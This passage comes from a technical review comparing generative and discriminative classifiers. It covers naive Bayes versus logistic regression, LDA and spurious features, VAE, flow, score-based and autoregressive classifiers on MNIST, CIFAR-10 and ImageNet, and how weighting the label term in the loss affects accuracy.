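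The guarantee that naive Bayes learns quickly is strongest when the features are independent within each class. Naive Bayes is then a correct model, so its error with unlimited training data is no higher than that of logistic regression. Ng and Jordan call this case unrealistic. In the more realistic cases, where naive Bayes has a higher error than logistic regression with unlimited data, the guarantee is also weaker.

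Their experiments supported the theory fairly well. On 15 datasets from a public repository, with tasks such as telling handwritten twos from threes, they plotted the error of both classifiers against the number of training examples, averaging over 1,000 random splits. Naive Bayes typically did better with few examples, but logistic regression caught up as the number grew and often overtook it. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on datasets too small to show whether it would have with more examples.

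Ng and Jordan's comparison was somewhat unfavourable to logistic regression on small samples. They did not use regularisation, which typically penalises large weights and often helps when data are scarce. When many boundaries separated the training data perfectly, they picked one at random. They argued that regularisation effectively changes the family of models, which is a reasonable argument in a test of the theory. But someone choosing a classifier for a small dataset would use regularisation, which would probably reduce the advantage of naive Bayes.

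Naive Bayes can learn from few examples largely because it assumes that features are independent, the same assumption that made it count "prize" twice. Ng and Jordan contrast their result with a 1975 analysis by Efron, who compared logistic regression with a generative model that allowed any correlations between features. When that model was correct, logistic regression needed only about 1.5 to 2 times as many examples. With 100 features, Efron's generative model has to estimate 5,050 variances and covariances, and it can't compute its usual boundary with fewer than about 100 examples.

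Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, concluded from their own experiments and simulations that the two regimes may not appear so reliably.

### Many classes and pretrained features

Ng and Jordan's proof covers only two classes and assumes that logistic regression directly minimises the number of training errors, which is usually too hard to compute. In practice, logistic regression minimises the logistic loss, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily. In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved that the contrast between log n and n still holds for this loss and for any fixed number of classes. Their proof needs conditions similar to Ng and Jordan's, and also requires the best linear classifier to have a logistic loss close to the lowest that any classifier could achieve.

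That would be a poor assumption for raw pixels, but it is more plausible for the outputs of a large network that has already learned useful features. Zheng and colleagues therefore froze seven pretrained vision networks and trained naive Bayes and logistic regression on their outputs. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. This time they regularised the logistic regression and tuned the regularisation on the full training set.

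Naive Bayes approached its limit faster in all 14 combinations of network and dataset, but it led on small samples and then fell behind in only eight of them. A classifier that approaches its limit quickly can still be less accurate at every sample size if that limit is poor enough. The crossover occurred in all six combinations where the network was trained with labels or captions, but in only two of the eight where it was trained on images alone. Zheng and colleagues suggest that training with labels or captions produces features that separate the classes more clearly.

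The experiments are better evidence than the theorem here. Zheng and colleagues measured the quantities that appear in their bound on the share of inputs with scores near zero. With these measurements, the bound falls below 100% only with more than about 150,000 features, even for the most favourable network, and the networks output at most a few thousand. The bound is pessimistic because the measurements are worst cases over pairs of classes, but it cannot explain why naive Bayes learned quickly on these features.

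### Core, spurious and noise features

In these analyses, the test data come from the same source as the training data. Li, Kumar and Pathak studied a simple problem in which a classifier can do well on such data by relying on a misleading feature. There are two classes, labelled −1 and +1, and three kinds of feature:

- The core feature follows a bell curve centred on the label, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The midpoint between the classes is more than six standard deviations from either centre, so this feature alone is enough to classify almost perfectly.
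- The spurious feature has only two values, one for each class. It matches the label 90% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise.
- The other features, 1,024 in the main experiment, are random noise unrelated to the label.

A classifier that used only the spurious feature would be right 90% of the time and always wrong on the minority group, the 10% of examples where the feature is misleading. Accuracy on that group therefore shows how well a classifier would perform if the correlation disappeared.

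The discriminative method was logistic regression without regularisation. When a linear boundary can separate the training examples perfectly, as it can here, this method finds the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest training examples. The generative method was linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class, with the same spread and correlations for both.

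The two methods were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but LDA did much better on the minority group. Even with only 16 training examples, LDA put almost no weight on the spurious feature, while logistic regression relied on that feature until it had thousands of examples. Logistic regression also gave more weight to the noise features. With over a thousand of these, every training example has a nearly unique noise pattern. A classifier can use the spurious feature for the majority and memorise the noise patterns of the exceptions. It then makes no training errors, but the memorised patterns are useless on new examples.

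LDA avoids this because it gives more weight to features that vary little within a class. When features are uncorrelated within each class, a feature's weight is the difference between its two class averages divided by its variance within a class. For the core feature this is 2/0.15², or about 89. If the spurious feature takes the values −1 and +1, its averages are −0.8 and +0.8 and its variance is 0.36, so its weight is about 4.4, which is too small to outweigh the core feature.

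That preference becomes a weakness when the core feature is less consistent. When Li, Kumar and Pathak raised the feature's standard deviation from 0.15 to 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary test data and the minority group. The formula may explain part of this. The weight of the core feature falls from 89 to 5.6, while the weight of the spurious feature stays at 4.4. The best weight for the spurious feature is only about 2.2, because a feature that matches the label 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. LDA gives it twice that weight because it treats a two-valued feature as if it followed a bell curve.

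With unlimited data and these weights, the two classifiers would perform as follows:

| Core feature's standard deviation is 0.6 | LDA | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Error on the minority group | 37% | 16% |

When the standard deviation is 0.15, LDA makes the same mistake about the spurious feature, but here the mistake barely lowers accuracy because the core feature's weight is so large.

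To map out when each method wins, Li, Kumar and Pathak varied the strength of the spurious feature and of the noise while keeping 32 training examples. Their maps have three main regions:

| Conditions | More accurate on ordinary test data | More accurate on the minority group |
|---|---|---|
| Strong noise | LDA | LDA |
| Moderate noise and a strong spurious feature | Logistic regression | LDA |
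| Weak noise | Logistic regression | Logistic regression |

The remaining combination, in which LDA does better on ordinary data but worse on the minority group, was extremely rare. Li, Kumar and Pathak conclude that neither approach is always better, even in a problem this simple. They expect the generative approach to improve relative to logistic regression as shortcuts or noise become stronger, because logistic regression then has more opportunity to overfit.

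Some of LDA's advantage may come from how the comparison was set up. Regularisation would limit how closely logistic regression could fit the noise. LDA's usual formula requires inverting a matrix, which is impossible with 16 examples and over a thousand features, so a program has to use a substitute for the inverse. The choice of substitute could affect the result.

A feature can also be consistent without being relevant. Suppose a hospital's scanner stamps a mark on 99.9% of the images of one disease and on only 0.1% of the others. By the same formula, LDA would give that mark a weight of about 500, compared with 89 for the core feature. A generative classifier of this kind therefore resists shortcuts only when they are less consistent than the real signal.

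### From linear models to deep networks

Thiry and Guth (2024), in *Classification-Denoising Networks*, extend Ng and Jordan's argument beyond linear models. They measure error by how far the predicted class probabilities are from the true ones. For a model trained on m examples, the average error is approximately

b + v/(2m)

where b is the error that remains with unlimited data and v measures how strongly the result depends on the particular sample. If both classifiers use the same family of models, b is never larger for the discriminative one. If the family contains the true distribution, b is zero for both and v is no larger for the generative one.

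Thiry and Guth suggest that b matters most for simple models, which are too rigid to fit the data, and v matters most for deep networks, which are flexible. If so, deep generative classifiers should have the advantage. In one of their examples, the generative and discriminative classifiers have the same b, but v is a hundred times smaller for the generative one, so it is more accurate at every sample size.

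This is a good reason to doubt that discriminative networks must always be more accurate, but it doesn't show that generative ones are. The formula holds only as the number of examples becomes very large, and Thiry and Guth warn that the terms it leaves out could be enormous for high-dimensional inputs. For a correct discriminative model, v equals the number of parameters. ResNet-50 has about 26 million parameters and ImageNet has about 1.2 million training images, so the second term would be about 11. Guessing uniformly among a thousand classes gives an error of at most 6.9 on the same scale, so the formula can't describe networks of this size trained on this much data.

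The claim that the discriminative classifier has the lower limit also assumes that both classifiers come from the same family, so it does not apply to a VAE and a CNN. The linear analyses take the features as given. In the Gaussian problem, the core feature is a single number that either method can use directly, but a deep network has to construct its features from pixels or words, and the training objective affects which ones it constructs. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by freezing the networks, so their experiments compare two ways of training the last layer rather than a fully generative network with a fully discriminative one.

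When researchers train whole networks, the size of the network can determine whether the two regimes appear. In the text-classification study *Generative or Discriminative?* (2025), one-layer generative transformers had no advantage on small training sets, where every method was close to guessing. With twelve layers, generative models beat the discriminative one when data were scarce. Ng and Jordan attribute the generative model's lead on small training sets to its being simple enough to learn quickly, but in these experiments the lead appeared only in larger models.

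## Experiments comparing VAEs with convolutional networks

Theory does not settle whether a deep generative classifier trained on raw pixels must be less accurate than a deep discriminative one. The usual evidence that it is less accurate comes from experiments with VAEs between about 2017 and 2021. This evidence is now mainly historical, because newer generative classifiers mostly use diffusion or autoregressive models. Accuracy was also not the researchers' main goal. Most wanted classifiers that resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause a mistake) or detect when an image belongs to none of the known classes.

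### How a VAE classifies an image

A VAE classifier can use a separate VAE for each class, such as one trained only on cats and another only on dogs, or a single conditional VAE that takes the label as an extra input. Either way, the classifier computes the ELBO of the image under each label and, with equal priors, chooses the label with the highest ELBO.

In symbols, the ELBO for class y is

ELBO(x, y) = E[log p(x|z, y)] − KL

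where z stands for the hidden variables, E is the average over the encoder's proposals, and KL is the penalty for proposals that are far from the prior. Many VAEs treat each pixel as the decoder's prediction plus Gaussian noise of a fixed size σ. The first term then depends on the squared differences between the image and the decoder's picture G(z, y), added up over all the pixels:

log p(x|z, y) = −‖x − G(z, y)‖² / 2σ² + constant

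Suppose σ is 1 and the image is a handwritten 4. Under the label "4", the squared differences add up to 12 and the penalty is 15, so the ELBO without its constant is −6 − 15 = −21. Under "9", they add up to 20 and the penalty is 14, so the ELBO is −10 − 14 = −24. The classifier chooses "4" by a margin of 3, or odds of about 20 to 1.

### Near-parity on handwritten digits

VAEs did well on MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. In *Safer Classification by Synthesis*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2017) trained one VAE per digit. They chose the digit whose VAE produced the picture closest to the image, measured by squared pixel differences, and ignored the ELBO's penalty. This rule classified 98.35% of the test images correctly. Their CNN was more accurate on ordinary digits, but the VAEs beat a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the most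 similar training image and reached 96.91%.

Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, came closer to the CNN's accuracy. They also trained one VAE per digit, but they used the encoder only during training because an attacker could fool it. To classify an image, they tried 8,000 random settings of the hidden variables for each of the ten digits, generating 80,000 pictures in total, then improved the best setting for each digit in 50 small steps. The method was 99.0% accurate, against 99.1% for the CNN. That is a difference of about ten errors on the 10,000 test images, which could easily be chance.

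*Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?* (Li, Bradshaw and Sharma, 2019) compared generative and discriminative classifiers built from similar parts, all with hidden variables. With 64 hidden variables, a discriminative classifier in which the image determines the hidden variables and these determine the label reached 98.98% accuracy. A generative classifier in which the label determines the hidden variables and these determine the image reached 98.72%, and one in which the hidden variables determine both the image and the label reached 97.45%.

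These results are weak evidence about photographs, because MNIST suits methods that compare pixels. The digits are nearly black and white, and two 4s often cover many of the same pixels, whereas two photographs of frogs may have hardly any matching pixels. Even the nearest-neighbour classifier, which learns no features, gets about 97% of MNIST digits right.

### The collapse on CIFAR-10

VAEs did far worse on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Two of Li and colleagues' generative designs each classified fewer than 50% of the test images correctly, while guessing would get 10%. VGG16, a CNN that they used in another experiment, reached 93.59%. Schott and colleagues got 54% in a preliminary run with one VAE per class.

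Deep CAMA, a different VAE classifier, also scored below 50% on CIFAR-10, both in its developers' tests and in *A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024). This confirms that VAEs of that period did badly, but it does not test whether a better VAE could do well.

A smaller experiment by Li and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison. They trained generative and discriminative VAE classifiers with similar networks on only two of the ten classes, airplanes and frogs. The four generative designs reached accuracies between 89.35% and 91.60%, while the two fully discriminative designs reached 95.65% and 96.00%. On 2,000 test images, the best generative classifier made 168 errors and the best discriminative one made 80.

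All six classifiers had hidden variables and used ten random samples of them for each label, so neither feature alone can explain the gap. Networks of roughly this size could also distinguish airplanes from frogs fairly well when they did not have to model the pixels. The experiment therefore supports Vapnik's objection for models of limited capacity, but it does not show why modelling the pixels reduced accuracy so much.

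### Comparing images pixel by pixel

Li and colleagues suspected that the squared pixel error was the cause. If a row of fur alternates between black (0) and white (1) pixels and the decoder draws it shifted by one pixel, every pixel is wrong by 1, so the squared error is 1 per pixel. A plain grey patch is wrong by only 0.5 at every pixel, so its squared error is 0.25 per pixel, a quarter of the error for the shifted fur.

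The formula also treats the remaining errors in different pixels as independent. The hidden variables can capture some of the dependence between pixels, which makes a VAE much more flexible than naive Bayes. But if they don't capture a shadow that covers 100 pixels, the model counts 100 separate errors. Naive Bayes made the same kind of mistake when it counted the word "prize" twice. If a similar dark patch happens to appear in the "frog" pictures but not in the "airplane" pictures, the shadow becomes strong but misleading evidence for a frog.

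Pixel distance can cause errors on digits too. Wang and colleagues showed a 5 that their method misclassified because the generator for another digit could produce a similar image. They suggested using a different measure of similarity, but warned that the search might then find images that score well without looking like the image being classified.

### The gap between the ELBO and the likelihood

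The looseness of the ELBO, which can differ between classes, is another possible cause. Li and colleagues reduced this problem with importance sampling. They drew K settings of the hidden variables from the encoder's distribution q and computed

log p(x, y) ≈ log [ (1/K) Σ p(x, z, y) / q(z|x, y) ]

where the sum runs over the K settings. Dividing by q corrects for the fact that the encoder proposes some settings more often than others. The ELBO averages the logarithms of these ratios, whereas importance sampling averages the ratios first and then takes the logarithm. If two samples have log-ratios of −5000 and −5004, averaging the logarithms gives −5002. Averaging the ratios first gives about −5000.7, because the better explanation dominates. As K grows, the estimate approaches the true value.

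With K = 10, their VAEs still classified fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. Schott and colleagues tightened the bound with a search instead, and their design reached only 54%. These results make a loose bound less likely to be the main cause, but do not rule it out. Ten samples may be too few for a photograph, and the search finds only the setting that best explains the image under each label, while the likelihood also depends on how many other settings explain it well.

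Li and colleagues also report a result for PixelCNN++, an autoregressive model that predicts each pixel from the earlier ones. It computes the likelihood exactly, so it has no gap of this kind. A version that received the label as an input reached 72.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far better than the VAEs but still about 21 points below VGG16. An exact likelihood was therefore not enough to match a CNN. It is unclear how much it helped, because PixelCNN++ also had much deeper networks than the VAEs and modelled pixels differently.

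### Weak and blurry decoders

The VAEs also had fairly small decoders. In the airplane and frog experiment, the decoder had a few fully connected layers followed by three layers that enlarged their output into an image. It had to produce 3,072 colour values from at most 128 hidden variables and a label.

A weak decoder tends to produce blurry images, and training with squared error adds to the blur. If the hidden variables do not record exactly where the stripes in the fur are, the prediction with the lowest average squared error is grey. The decoder then smooths away fine texture that might help distinguish a cat from a dog. Because the squared error and the weak decoder make each other worse, their effects are hard to separate.

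Adding hidden variables does not necessarily improve accuracy. When Li and colleagues raised the number of hidden variables from 16 to 128 on MNIST, the accuracy of their better generative design stayed between 98.7% and 99.0%. Zimmermann, Schott and colleagues (2021), in *Score-Based Generative Classifiers*, cite a 2020 study by Chen, Xie and Zhu in which more hidden variables improved a VAE's likelihood on MNIST but reduced its classification accuracy. None of these experiments changed only the decoder on CIFAR-10, so they do not show how much a stronger decoder would have helped.

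### VAEs on borrowed features

In their most informative experiment, Li and colleagues trained VAE classifiers on image features instead of pixels. They extracted the features by passing each photograph through part of a VGG16 network already trained on CIFAR-10. One version used features from the ninth convolutional layer, and the other used features from the first fully connected layer, which comes after all the convolutional layers and is therefore closer to the network's output.

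The generative classifiers now came close to VGG16's own accuracy of 93.59%:

| How the classifier connects its variables | Ninth convolutional layer | First fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Generative: label → hidden variables → features | 88.33% | 93.21% |
| Generative: label ← hidden variables → features | 91.76% | 92.55% |
| Discriminative: features → hidden variables → label | 93.21% | 93.49% |

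So a VAE can classify the ten CIFAR-10 classes with 93% accuracy when it receives suitable inputs, despite its hidden variables, sampling and approximate likelihood. The decoders in this experiment were ordinary fully connected networks, which are not especially powerful.

Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to a better measure of similarity. Two photographs of frogs can differ in almost every pixel but have similar VGG16 features. The squared error between features is called a perceptual loss, and earlier research found that it agrees well with people's judgements of which images look alike.

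However, most of the accuracy comes from the borrowed features. VGG16 had learned them from the labels of the same dataset, so they already largely separated the classes. Zhao and colleagues later built a VAE classifier that uses features from VGG networks along with the original image. They likewise attribute its high accuracy to the discriminative features, and its resistance to adversarial examples to the generative part.

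The table supports this reading. On the later features, the generative classifiers were only 0.3 and 0.9 points less accurate than the discriminative one. On the earlier features, which VGG16 had processed less, they were 1.5 and 4.9 points less accurate. The gap was therefore larger when the VAE had to do more of the processing. Two layers are too few to establish a trend, though, and Li and colleagues chose them because they allowed an accuracy of about 90%. Even earlier layers might have given a larger gap.

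Such a classifier is also generative only in a limited sense. If f(x) stands for the features of image x, the full likelihood has two parts:

p(x|y) = p(f(x)|y) × p(x|f(x), y)

The first part is the probability of the features given the class. The second is the probability of the exact image among all images with those features. The VAE models only the first part, so its ranking of the classes is right only if the second part is about the same for every class. In effect, VGG16's discriminative training determined which details of the photograph are treated as irrelevant.

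A stricter test would take the features from a network trained without labels. Zheng and colleagues included such networks in their experiments with frozen features, but they used naive Bayes rather than a VAE.

### A score-based classifier on raw pixels

Zimmermann and colleagues kept the generative approach and the raw pixels but replaced the VAE with a score-based model, a close relative of a diffusion model. It learns how to change a noisy image slightly to make it more probable, which removes a little of the noise. Following these changes without adding randomness gives a smooth path between each image and a point of pure noise.

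The path also gives the likelihood of the image:

log p(x|y) = log p(noise point) + ∫ (∇·v) dt

Here v is the direction and speed along the path from the image to the noise, and ∇·v measures how quickly neighbouring paths spread apart. The integral adds up this spreading over the whole path. The calculation is like that of a normalizing flow, but with continuous change instead of separate layers. The classifier repeats the calculation for each of the ten labels and chooses the label with the highest likelihood.

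Zimmermann and colleagues first considered using one model per class, as Schott and colleagues had done. But this left each model with only a tenth of the training images, which made training unstable and caused overfitting. They therefore trained a single model that takes the label as an input, so that it could use what the classes had in common.

The score-based classifier nearly matched a WideResNet, a strong CNN, on CIFAR-10. It reached 95.04% accuracy against the WideResNet's 95.42%, a difference of 38 errors in 10,000 test images. Both used only simple changes to the training images, such as flipping and cropping. Normalizing flows reached 67% to 90% in the earlier studies that Zimmermann and colleagues list. The best discriminative network in their comparison, a large vision transformer, reached 99.50%, but it had first been trained on a far larger set of images.

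It did so even though using the label could save the model at most 3.3 of the roughly 9,550 bits it needs to encode an average CIFAR-10 image.

The score-based classifier also shows that a generative classifier can handle photographs without discriminative features, although the VAE did much better with VGG16 features. Nor does training on squared pixel errors by itself prevent accurate classification, because score-based models also minimise them. But score-based models minimise errors in removing noise, at many noise levels, whereas a VAE must reconstruct the whole image from a short latent code.

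Zimmermann and colleagues changed too many things at once to show which of the suspected causes had held VAEs back. Their model computed the likelihood differently, used a different network and training objective, and did not have to compress the image. It was also very slow. One calculation of the likelihood and its gradients, which they needed to test adversarial attacks, took about 90 minutes on a graphics processor.

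### How far the VAE results generalise

The failure of VAEs on CIFAR-10 is good evidence only about small VAEs that model pixels. A score-based generative classifier came close to the accuracy of a CNN on CIFAR-10, which is enough to refute the claim that all generative classifiers must do much worse on such images. This result could not show that the same would hold for ImageNet, where researchers later tested diffusion classifiers, because CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and very small photographs.

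The score-based model also lacks the short description that makes VAEs attractive to people who want an interpretable model. A VAE with 128 hidden variables summarises a photograph in 128 numbers, some of which a person might hope to interpret. The score-based model turns the photograph into a noise vector of 3,072 numbers, as many as the image itself contains. It nearly closed the accuracy gap for generative classifiers, but gave up the short description to do so. None of these experiments closed the gap on CIFAR-10 with a short description learned from pixels alone.

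## Experiments that change the training objective

Zimmermann and colleagues' score-based classifier reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, although knowing the label could barely improve its performance on the training objective. Most generative models trained for likelihood alone classify much worse. Several groups have given the label more weight in the training objective to test whether the objective causes this lower accuracy.

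### Why ignoring the label costs so little

Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, explain the problem by splitting the training loss in two. The probability of an image x together with its label y is p(x) p(y|x), so

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y|x)

The image term, −log p(x), measures how much information is needed to describe the image. The label term, −log p(y|x), measures how much more is needed to name the class once the image is known. Training on p(x|y) gives the same loss as the sum of these terms, apart from a constant, because p(x, y) also equals p(x|y) p(y) and the class frequencies p(y) are fixed.

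Suppose a model describes images well but learns nothing about their labels. With C equally common classes, it gives each label a probability of 1/C, so its label term is log C. A perfect classifier's label term would be close to zero, so learning nothing about the labels increases the loss by only about log C.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and Fetaya and colleagues' flow uses about 3.47 bits to encode each one, or about 10,660 bits per image. Identifying one of ten labels takes 3.3 bits, or 0.03% of the image's total. This would explain why earlier researchers had found that giving a generative model the labels did not improve its likelihood and sometimes lowered it slightly.

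A confident mistake adds more to the loss than ignoring the label does. If a model gives the true label a probability of one in a million, its label term is 20 bits, six times what it would be if the model guessed evenly. Fetaya and colleagues suspected that this risk might lead the model to merge the classes. They tried two changes meant to reduce the penalty for confident mistakes, but neither helped much.

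The argument shows that the reward for learning the labels is small, but a model can still learn them. The score-based classifier learned them well, and even Fetaya and colleagues' flow, trained on plain likelihood, classified 56.8% of the test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

### More weight on the label

Fetaya and colleagues then trained the same kind of flow with a different loss:

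−log p(x|y)/D − log p(y|x)

Here D is the number of colour values, 3,072. Dividing by D gives the label about 3,000 times as much weight, relative to the image, as it has in plain likelihood. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 83.2%, while bits per dimension worsened from 3.47 to 3.54, so the flow used about 215 more bits per image, an increase of 2%. That increase is small for a gain of 26 points in accuracy, but it is 65 times the most the label could save, so training for likelihood alone would never favour this model.

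Fetaya and colleagues also changed the design, reserving a few of the flow's hidden variables for the class and using the rest for everything else. This version did slightly better on both measures, reaching 84.0% accuracy at 3.53 bits per dimension.

Fetaya and colleagues also tested the autoregressive model PixelCNN++. Giving the label more weight in the loss raised accuracy from 25.5% to 85.8% but worsened bits per dimension from 3.05 to 3.34. The 25.5% is surprisingly low, given that Li and colleagues report 72.4% for a version that takes the label as an input. In Fetaya and colleagues' version, the label only selects which of ten distributions to use for the next pixel. How the label enters the network may therefore affect accuracy as much as its weight in the loss does.

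In 2020, Ardizzone, Mackowiak and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*. They kept the same flow network and training settings and varied the weight γ in the loss

−log p(x)/D − γ log p(y|x)

Plain likelihood corresponds to γ = 1/3,072, or about 0.0003. They also trained the same network as an ordinary discriminative classifier, along with a ResNet of matching design. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

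| Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Flow, plain likelihood | 38.3% | 4.81 |
| Flow, plain likelihood with fixed class centres | 60.0% | 4.83 |
| Flow, γ = 1 | 89.7% | 5.25 |
| Flow, label term only | 91.3% | 17.27 |
| Same network, ordinary discriminative training | 90.8% | – |
| ResNet | 93.5% | – |

Ardizzone and colleagues attribute the poor result for plain likelihood to how its loss uses the class centres in the space where the flow places images. The loss for an image depends on its distance to the centre of its own class but not on its distances to the other centres.

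If an image lies one unit from each of two class centres, the flow gives the correct class a probability of 50%. Moving the wrong centre to three units from the image raises this to 98%, but the plain-likelihood loss for that image stays the same. The label term depends on the distance to the wrong centre, so training with it pushes that centre away. Without it, the centres tend to drift together, and the flow ends up modelling images in general.

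Holding the class centres apart during training raised accuracy by almost 22 points without giving the label any extra weight, and worsened the model's fit to the images by only 0.02 bits per dimension. Much of the initial failure therefore had little to do with a conflict between modelling images and classifying them.

The comparison also separates the effect of the objective from that of the architecture. The flow with γ = 1 was 3.8 points less accurate than the ResNet, but the same invertible network was 2.7 points less accurate even when trained as an ordinary discriminative classifier. The generative objective therefore accounts for only about one point, which is small enough that another training run might change it noticeably.

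### The accuracy curve on ImageNet

Mackowiak and colleagues used the same approach on ImageNet, calling the label weight β. They trained one flow architecture, modelled on ResNet-50, with eight different weights:

| Label weight β | Accuracy | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (image term only) | – | 2.59 |
| 1 | 67.3% | 4.34 |
| 2 | 71.7% | 6.14 |
| 4 | 73.7% | 8.72 |
| 8 | 74.6% | 12.35 |
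| 16 | 75.5% | 17.43 |
| 32 | 76.2% | 22.68 |
| ∞ (label term only) | 76.3% | 47.01 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | – |

They appear to have divided the image term by the number of colour values, about 150,000 for these pictures. If so, even β = 1 gives the label about 150,000 times its weight in plain likelihood. In that case, the table contains no classifier trained on plain likelihood, and the 67.3% already depends heavily on the label term.

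With the label term alone, the flow was 1.1 points less accurate than ResNet-50. The label term doesn't reward describing images, so that can't explain the gap. The requirement that every layer be invertible is a more likely cause. Adding the image term, with β = 1, lowered accuracy by another nine points. The corresponding drop on CIFAR-10 was only one or two points.

The first increases in the label weight β were the most useful. Raising β from 1 to 2 improved accuracy by 4.4 points and worsened likelihood by 1.8 bits per dimension. Raising it from 8 to infinity improved accuracy by only 1.7 points and worsened likelihood by almost 35 bits per dimension.

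The figure for β = 1 may not be reliable, because it is hard to reconcile with a later result. Chen and colleagues tested that model on 100 of the ImageNet classes and measured an accuracy of only 51.1%. Choosing among 100 classes should be easier than choosing among 1,000, and every ResNet they tested scored at least 88% on the smaller task. Mackowiak and colleagues averaged predictions over ten crops of each picture, but this usually adds only a little accuracy.

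### Larger models that classify worse

Chen and colleagues found that larger next-scale autoregressive models classified images less accurately. These models represent an image as a series of token maps, from coarse to fine, and predict each map from the coarser ones and the label. If a generative classifier performs poorly because its network is too small to both describe images and separate classes, a larger network should help.

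Chen and colleagues compared models of four sizes on 100 ImageNet classes, before and after fine-tuning designed to strengthen the label's effect. FID measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real images, so lower is better.

| Layers | Accuracy | FID | Accuracy after fine-tuning | FID after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 83.3% | 12.00 | 88.7% | 4.03 |
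| 20 | 80.8% | 8.48 | 88.9% | 3.02 |
| 24 | 75.7% | 6.20 | 84.9% | 2.63 |
| 30 | 65.0% | 5.26 | 71.6% | 2.54 |

Before fine-tuning, the largest model generated the best images but classified least accurately. Chen and colleagues think that structure already visible in the image dilutes the information from the label. Once the coarse maps show a bird's outline and colours, a powerful model can predict the finer maps well even when the label is wrong. They found that larger models gave images higher likelihoods under both right and wrong labels, and increasingly confused similar classes, such as cocks and hens.

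Raising the likelihoods for both labels can reduce accuracy only if it changes the difference between them. Suppose a small model gives a picture of a hen a log-likelihood of −3000 under "hen" and −3005 under "cock", while a larger one gives −2900 and −2899. The larger model fits the picture about 100 units better but assigns it to the wrong class. It still scores much better on plain likelihood, because the label can contribute so little to the total.

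The fine-tuning method, called condition contrastive alignment, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself. Let r(y) be the logarithm of p(x|y) in the current model minus its logarithm in the copy. For an image with correct label y and a randomly chosen wrong label y′, the loss is

−log σ(b r(y)) − λ log σ(−b r(y′))

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and b and λ are settings chosen in advance. Raising the likelihood under the correct label lowers the loss, and so does reducing it under the wrong one. The second part supplies the push away from wrong classes that plain likelihood lacks.

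Fine-tuning improved accuracy at every model size. The largest model gained 6.7 points but was still 17 points less accurate than the smallest, compared with 18 points before fine-tuning.

Some of the low accuracy came from noisy likelihood estimates. Chen and colleagues added noise to the compressed version of an image, too little for people to see much difference, and 69% of the tokens changed. Averaging the likelihoods over ten noisy versions raised the smallest model's accuracy from 83.3% to 88.3% without retraining. Fine-tuning alone had raised accuracy by about the same amount, and the two together reached 89.7%.

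Not all generative classifiers get worse with size. Sudakov and colleagues compared large and extra-large versions of several models on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell from 64.0% to 55.9% for LlamaGen, an autoregressive model that reads tokens in a fixed order. It barely changed for a diffusion model (76.9% and 76.7%) and rose for a model that can read tokens in any order. Image quality improved for all three, so a model can generate better images without classifying less accurately.

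Sudakov and colleagues also found some support for the dilution explanation. In their any-order model, a token was most informative about the class when the model had already been given about 70 of the 256 tokens. Tokens predicted later were less informative, perhaps because the model could infer them from their neighbours. With one of the two image compressors they tested, leaving out roughly the last 50 tokens gave the best accuracy.

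### A real conflict or a badly weighted loss?

The flow experiments provide the best evidence of a real conflict. Each increase in the label weight raised accuracy and worsened likelihood, and on ImageNet this continued across the whole range of weights. That fits Vapnik's objection that describing the whole input uses up limited capacity.

This conflict cannot exist for a perfect model, because the exact p(x|y) minimises both terms whatever their weights, so the trade-off must come from limits on the network, the data or the training. If network capacity is the main limit, a larger flow should be able to improve both accuracy and likelihood. Mackowiak and colleagues could not test this because they measured their curve for only one network size.

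Limited capacity also can't explain why larger next-scale models classify worse. A badly weighted loss is a better explanation, because it lets a model get worse at distinguishing the classes while its total score improves.

Fetaya and colleagues replaced the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with grey photographs from CIFAR-10, which made the images much harder to describe but left the digits unchanged. When the training objective gave extra weight to the label, the flow was 98% accurate on these images and 99% accurate on ordinary MNIST, although bits per dimension rose from 1.10 to 4.58. Irrelevant detail therefore did not prevent accurate classification when the label had enough weight. However, digits are easy to recognise, and a harder task might leave the flow with less spare capacity.

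In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak compared three objectives for detecting toxic online comments, using the same transformer architecture and number of parameters each time. On ordinary test data the results were:

| The model learns to predict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The label from the text | 91.4% |
| The text, and then the label from the text | 91.7% |
| The text from the label | 79.8% |

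Learning to predict the text as well as the label did not reduce accuracy, but the model that predicted the text from the label was almost 12 points less accurate. Both tasks involve the same joint probability, because p(x) p(y|x) and p(y) p(x|y) are equal. Predicting the label after the text gives the class probabilities directly, whereas in a generative classifier they must be calculated from a small difference between two large log-likelihoods. So on this task, the loss of accuracy came from using p(x|y) to classify, not from modelling the text. The generative version did better on comments where misleading cues pointed to the wrong label.

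A label term can also improve a generative model. *Back to Basics* (2025) added a classification loss partway through a diffusion model's network and hid the label from the earlier layers so that the network could not copy it. The added loss improved the model's results. Chen and colleagues' contrastive fine-tuning also improved image quality and accuracy. Neither result rules out a conflict between the label term and likelihood, because a model can generate more convincing images while assigning lower likelihoods to real ones.

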